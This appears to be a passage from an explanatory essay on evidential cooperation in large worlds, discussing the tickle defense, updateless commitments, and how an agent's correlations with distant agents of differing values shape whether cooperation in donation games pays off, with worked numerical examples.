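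### When knowing makes everyone worse off

Now suppose a player can learn her output by introspection. She then prefers D whichever output she finds, although she preferred C before she looked. If all 20 players look and defect, they each get $5 instead of $38.

In Oesterheld's example, a postal clerk puts a player in this position by telling her that he expects only one other player to cooperate. On that forecast, she gets $2 if she posts her C and $7 if she changes it to a D. The clerk expects so little cooperation because the other players have heard much the same thing and reasoned the same way. Oesterheld still favors posting the C, as the updateless choice.

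He illustrates the reasoning with counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses her $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she would have chosen that policy beforehand. Likewise, a player who posts her C is following the policy she would have committed to before she met the clerk.

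Oesterheld distinguishes this from the commitments CDT would recommend. Someone who learns that Omega will copy her tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow has a causal reason to commit now, because the copies will inherit her commitment. Distant agents are not copied from her future self, so she can't cause them to cooperate in this way. She has to rely on her commitment being evidence that they commit too.

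Updateless choice would also solve the problem of the last look. An updateless player can still cooperate after discovering that her output is C. She has no reason to switch, because she is following the policy that was best before the discovery.

### Whether a later act can honor a commitment never made

Most people have made no such commitment, and it is unclear whether they can act as though they had. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is optimistic about a general commitment to benefit the values of the agents one does ECL with. It suggests making the commitment early, since an agent's correlations may weaken as it learns more. A commenter, who finds the matter confusing, replies that intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it.

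The commenter imagines a later self who can take an action that is much better for a broad range of values than for his own. He thinks that taking it would not be evidence that his earlier self was truly committed, and so would not be evidence that others in the earlier self's position were committed either. The later self knows why he is acting, and he knows that his decision did not come from maximizing expected utility for those values. This knowledge screens off his act from the earlier commitment. At most, his act is evidence about agents who decide as he does in that same concrete situation.

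This is the tickle defense again, applied to two stages of one person's life. It is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that cooperating now will be evidence of a commitment she remembers never making. It is weaker if something she did earlier determines what she does now, or if she has been updateless all along, because then the commitment or the policy is the reason for her act. Oesterheld mentions other arguments for updateless choice that do not depend on precommitment, but he considers them less well established and does not use them.

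### Evidence worth having

Not everything an agent learns about itself threatens cooperation. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, asks which evidence an EDT agent would want. He assumes that agents cannot observe or predict one another's choices, and he shows that most evidence then leaves an agent's correlations unchanged on average, making them stronger in some cases and weaker in others. The condition is that the evidence must be equally likely whichever act the agent chooses. If so,

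δ = Σ P(e) × δ(e),

where δ(e) is the evidential gap after learning e. For example, a player may think it equally likely that another player uses her procedure, in which case δ is 0.64, or an unrelated one, in which case it is zero. Her δ is 0.32 before she finds out, and it averages 0.32 afterward. But learning her output fails the condition, because the output is C with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. After that discovery δ is zero in every case.

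An EDT agent will often pay for evidence that meets the condition. In one of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test would reveal whether δ is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying $1 brings an expected $1.50 in the first case and $0.30 in the second, so both agents want to take the test if it is cheap enough.

The results are stranger when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose that Alice's choice may be evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. Each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent. Each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others, and $0.10 to check one link. Alice does best to send money to Carol, because Bob's analogous act is to send money to Alice. If she does this without checking any link, she gains $0.50 on average. If she first checks her own link to Bob, she gains only $0.15, because Bob will then check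 his link to Carol and keep his money half the time. If she instead checks Carol's link to her, she gains $0.90, because Bob will then check Alice's link to him and pay exactly when her choice is evidence about his.

Finnveden also warns that when Alice works out how much Carol's choice reveals about her own, she must leave out what she has decided. If she includes her decision, the probability of her act is 1 or 0 whatever Carol does, so she will always find that Carol's choice reveals nothing.

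Finnveden also considers what an EDT agent would want from a successor that acts on its behalf. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. An updateless successor would see its choice as strong evidence about any similar successor that Bob had chosen. If there is a 50% chance that Bob chose one, it would expect to gain $4 by cooperating. But if Alice's choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's, she expects to do $1 better with a successor that always defects. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents that it was correlated with when it made the choice, not those that the successor is correlated with. In the donation game, a δ of 0.64 can therefore give a player reason to bind herself to C before she examines her output, but once she knows the output, EDT gives her no reason to do so.

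## Estimating how much evidence remains, and about whom

An agent that has almost finished deliberating may still be slightly unsure of its output. In the 20-player donation game, a player who is 99% sure should already defect. But ECL involves far more than 20 agents, and a δ too small to matter among 20 may matter among a billion.

### Nearly certain players

Suppose again that K is the output of a shared procedure and that each player has a one in ten chance of sending the wrong letter. A player who is 99% sure that the output is C expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.899 if she cooperates and 0.833 if she defects, so her δ is 0.066. Cooperating costs her $5, and each other player who cooperates is worth $2 to her. With 19 other players, δ is too small to justify cooperating. With 39, she expects $5.13 more from them if she cooperates, which is more than the $5 cost.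 In general, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the number of other players is greater than 2.5/δ.

| Confidence that the output is C | δ | Other players needed for C to win |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.39 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.066 | 39 |
| 99.9% | 0.0071 | 355 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0000071 | about 352,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

Near the bottom of the table, a player with a tenth as much doubt needs ten times as many other players to make cooperation worthwhile. Only complete certainty rules out cooperation, because δ is then zero, and zero times any number of players is zero.

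These figures depend heavily on how careless the players are. If a player who is 99% sure of C sends D, either she slipped or she was wrong about the output. When one letter in ten is a slip, the odds are 11 to 1 that she slipped, so her D is weak evidence about the others. If only one letter in a thousand is a slip, she was probably wrong about the output, and δ is 0.91. Cooperating is then $29.50 better even with 19 others. So a player can be very sure of her output and still have strong evidence about the others, if she is even more reliable at acting on that output.

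### A billion small effects

Oesterheld makes the argument from large numbers without a model of self-knowledge. He is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us in whether they cooperate. The number of remaining agents may still be enormous. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter that free riders also benefit from its help.

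Oesterheld thinks this usually isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone is talked into a sacrifice by a tiny chance of an immense reward. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, many small and nearly independent chances of a correlation make it nearly certain that some agents cooperate. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives the exception of an agent that probably influences nobody but has a small chance of influencing everyone at once. The FAQ calls this view unlikely, except as a consequence of great confidence in CDT.

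The tickle defense also raises a worry about very small probabilities. A player who is nearly sure of her output is still slightly unsure about a single fact on which all the others' choices depend. Suppose that she is 99% sure of C and has a billion fellow players. Her δ of 0.066 means that the expected number of other cooperators is 66 million higher if she cooperates, but the actual number will be about 900 million if the output is C and about 100 million if it is D. The chance of the lower number is 0.1% if she cooperates and 8.3% if she defects. If she is 99.9999% sure of C, the two chances are one in nine million and nine in a million. EDT still recommends C, because it maximizes expected utility and the large number of players makes up for the small δ. But having more players doesn't make the benefit any more likely, so someone who refuses to act on very small probabilities could reasonably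 object.

The effects also have to point mostly in the same direction, since a negative correlation would mean that one agent's cooperation is a sign of defection elsewhere. Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations are common. Suppose you think that 0.1% of evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you learn that one randomly chosen agent does. You would presumably raise your estimate slightly rather than lower it. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. More generally, the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, so with n agents the average covariance between two of them can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)), though it can be as high as 1/4. For 20 agents the lower limit is about −0.013, and it approaches zero as the number of agents grows. This limit applies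 only to the average, however, and a particular agent might be unusual.

An infinite universe raises a separate difficulty, because ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite total whether each of infinitely many copies gains $1 or $2. The FAQ treats this as a problem for ethics in general rather than one that especially affects ECL.

### What remains when acts are uncorrelated

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Treutlein uses game theory to express the dependence on δ. His model has many players in separate universes. Each has a type, which represents its values and circumstances, and forms beliefs about the others' types. He analyzes their choices using the dependency equilibrium, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2007. This is a joint belief about what all the players will do, under which each player's acts have the highest expected utility conditional on doing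 them. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain in *Dependency Equilibria* that the concept keeps the standard assumption that players' choices are causally independent but drops the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

The donation game has a dependency equilibrium at the point where Skyrms's deliberator stops. If all 20 players are about 97.8% sure that the shared procedure yields C, C and D have the same conditional expected utility for each player, and each player chooses C with probability 0.88. Universal defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

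Treutlein proves that if the acts in a dependency equilibrium are independent of one another, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best given its beliefs about the others. This is because conditioning on one's own act then doesn't change the probabilities of the others' acts. He mostly assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that a player values the sum of what happens in each universe. The others' contributions are then a constant that a player's own act neither affects nor provides evidence about, so each player optimizes its own universe for its own values. This is the conclusion of the tickle-defense objection, and it holds for any number of players.

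He also proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is better than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none. Almost any mutually beneficial deal is therefore possible with a suitable joint belief. But the model assumes that belief without explaining where the correlations come from, so it can't show that an agent who knows itself well is entitled to hold it.

### The cost of being copied by one's own side

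So far every player has wanted something different, namely money in their own account. In a large universe, many of the agents who decide as I do will also share my values. They have nothing to offer me in a trade, since they are already pursuing what I want, but they affect how much I lose by trading. If my decision to compromise is evidence that they compromise too, I should expect each of them to do a little less for the values we share.

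Suppose that helping costs c by the helper's own values and is worth b to someone with different values. Let there be N₁ distant agents who share my values, with an evidential gap of δ₁, and N₂ agents with other values, with a gap of δ₂. If each of the N₂ agents could help me as I could help them, then helping is worthwhile when

b × N₂ × δ₂ > c × (1 + N₁ × δ₁).

In Oesterheld's example of the agent who wants to reduce suffering, c is 1 and b is 100. Suppose a billion agents share her values and a billion have other values, δ₁ is 0.5, and δ₂ is 0.001. If she helps, she can expect a million more agents with other values to help her, which is worth 100 million. But she can also expect 500 million agents who share her values to give up 1 each, which leaves her 400 million worse off. With ten times as many agents in both groups, the loss would be ten times larger. Helping becomes worthwhile only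 if δ₂ is above 0.005. When both populations are huge, the outcome depends on how the correlations are divided between the two groups.

In Treutlein's model too, when there are many players, what a player produces in its own universe hardly matters to it, and its possible gains and losses from a deal both depend on how likely it thinks the various types are. He argues that these probabilities can also include uncertainty about whether other players are similar enough for ECL. A player that is certain everyone relevant shares its type can't gain from trade.

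The gains can shrink faster than the other type's share does. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources and can invest them in either type's values, with square-root returns. If each type assigns probability p to another player being of the other type, the best symmetrical compromise yields a proportional gain of √(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1, which is 41% when p is one half but only 0.6% when p is one tenth. He finds that the gains decline more slowly with logarithmic returns.

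### Which reasons other agents share

According to Oesterheld, if an agent does something only because of reason X, its act is not evidence about agents who don't know or care about X. When Anna bandages her right arm to stop the bleeding, she doesn't learn that people in general are likely to bandage things. The same rule applies to ECL. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds with 19 people who make fun of superrationality has no reason to expect them to cooperate in return.

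The rule also prevents players from making exceptions for themselves. A player named Dennis might like the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", since he would do best if everyone else followed it. But the other players have no such reason to favor Dennis. At most, his reasoning is evidence that a player named Dana is making an exception for Dana.

For ECL to work, an agent's reason for helping must be one that agents with other values can share. "Helping is evidence that others will help my values" seems to qualify, because it doesn't mention any particular value. But real decisions usually depend on more than one consideration, and self-knowledge may remove the evidence from only some of them.

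Suppose that the agent who cares about suffering will help only if the case for cooperating survives the reasoning she shares with agents of all values, and if she can bring herself to leave some suffering unrelieved. Agents with her values are like her in both respects. Agents who care about art share the general reasoning but must overcome a different attachment, unrelated to hers. If each condition holds independently with probability one half, the evidential gaps are as follows.

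| What she already knows | Gap for agents with her values | Gap for agents who care about art |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.33 |
| She can bring herself to help | 1 | 0.5 |
| The general case holds | 1 | 0 |

Knowing her own feelings makes her act better evidence about the art lovers. But once she has settled the general question, her act is evidence only about whether people who share her attachment to reducing suffering manage to set it aside. She has no need to trade with those people, and her helping is a sign that they are giving up something she wants.

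This partial version of the tickle-defense objection is in some ways more damaging than the original, because the agent needs to have worked out only the part of its reasoning that agents with other values share, not its output. Anyone who has studied the arguments for ECL and reached a view on them may have done that long before choosing. The objection's weak point is its assumption that the two attachments are unrelated. If the ability to set aside one's own aims for the sake of a deal is a general trait, or depends on general reasoning, then the last gap in the table is above zero.

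### Whether correlation follows values

DiGiovanni thinks it plausibly does, and takes this as a reason to doubt that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He later wrote that his case "basically holds up", though he thought other topics mattered more.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim argues for the same conclusion from the origins of similarity. He thinks that for two agents' choices to be correlated, the agents must share a decision theory, process evidence in compatible ways and have encountered compatible evidence. He thinks agents who meet all these conditions probably do so because they have similar genes, experiences or architecture, which also shape their values. He asks who is more likely to be correlated with Alice after lunch: Alice before lunch, or a randomly chosen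 believer in superrationality from elsewhere in the universe who has no common origin with her. Most people would choose the earlier Alice. Jim wrote the piece in 2023 and published it with a warning that it may no longer reflect his views.

The comparison concerns one pair of agents at a time, but the inequality above also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Near-duplicates of Alice may be extremely rare compared with agents who reach similar conclusions in other ways. If those other agents are a thousand times as numerous, and helping is worth 100 times what the helper gives up, then δ₂ can be as low as a hundred-thousandth of δ₁. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. Jim also argues that a change of mood is enough to break correlations, but this fragility would weaken Alice's correlation with her near-duplicates too. It supports his conclusion only if it weakens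 her correlations with other agents more.

Oesterheld is skeptical of the worry that we are correlated only with close copies of ourselves, because agents who use the same decision theory can still differ widely in their values and in how they assign conditional probabilities. He admits that the lack of an agreed decision theory makes it hard to draw firm conclusions. His reply establishes that agents with different values can follow the same rule, but not that they will apply it with the same result. If they assign conditional probabilities differently, they may well disagree about whether to help.

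Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an act. This helps somewhat, because two agents with quite different options and aims may share no concrete acts but can still both become more inclined to help other value systems. It is also easier to believe that they share reasons for such a general decision than for a concrete act. However, an agent is likely to settle such general questions early, and its later concrete acts may then no longer be evidence about how others settled them.

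An agent correlated with others who have different values still needs some idea of what those values are. Jim doubts that anyone can work this out, because the agents correlated with Alice are not a representative sample of all the agents who practice ECL, and she might help the wrong ones. The FAQ, however, suggests that even a narrow group may have roughly representative values.

### Estimates that no one can check

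These disagreements are hard to resolve partly because δ compares two conditional predictions, and an agent can test at most one of them. A player who sends C may later find out how the others behaved, which bears on her prediction for that case, but she never finds out what they would have done if she had sent D. She can't check either prediction when the other agents are distant.

Two players can therefore agree on everything observable and still differ about δ. Suppose both give themselves an even chance of cooperating and expect half of the others to cooperate. The first thinks the others' chance of cooperating is 0.6 if she cooperates and 0.4 if she defects, while the second puts these chances at 0.55 and 0.45. Under EDT, in the 20-player game, the first should cooperate and the second should defect, and neither will ever see evidence that she was wrong. Agents who differ in this way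 may also miss a deal that both would have welcomed.

A long record of past games might not help estimate the correlation between agents. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, the record would show no correlation between them, because neither agent's choice ever varied. He nevertheless expects the right correlations to follow from a solution to decision theory and to the problem of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. Such a solution would probably depend on prior beliefs, but he thinks one can still speak of a correct answer.

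jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, is more pessimistic about a related problem. Functional decision theory asks what would follow if a computation had a different output from the one it actually has. She argues that this question is not well posed, and that the theory is therefore ill-defined. EDT avoids the worst of this criticism because it needs only the agent's conditional degrees of belief, which exist even if nothing in mathematics singles out the correct ones. But the advice that it gives then depends on those beliefs. In a donation game with a billion other players, C wins if δ is greater than 2.5 in a billion. A player who puts it at one in a million will cooperate and a player who puts it at zero will defect, and no observation could show which of them is right.
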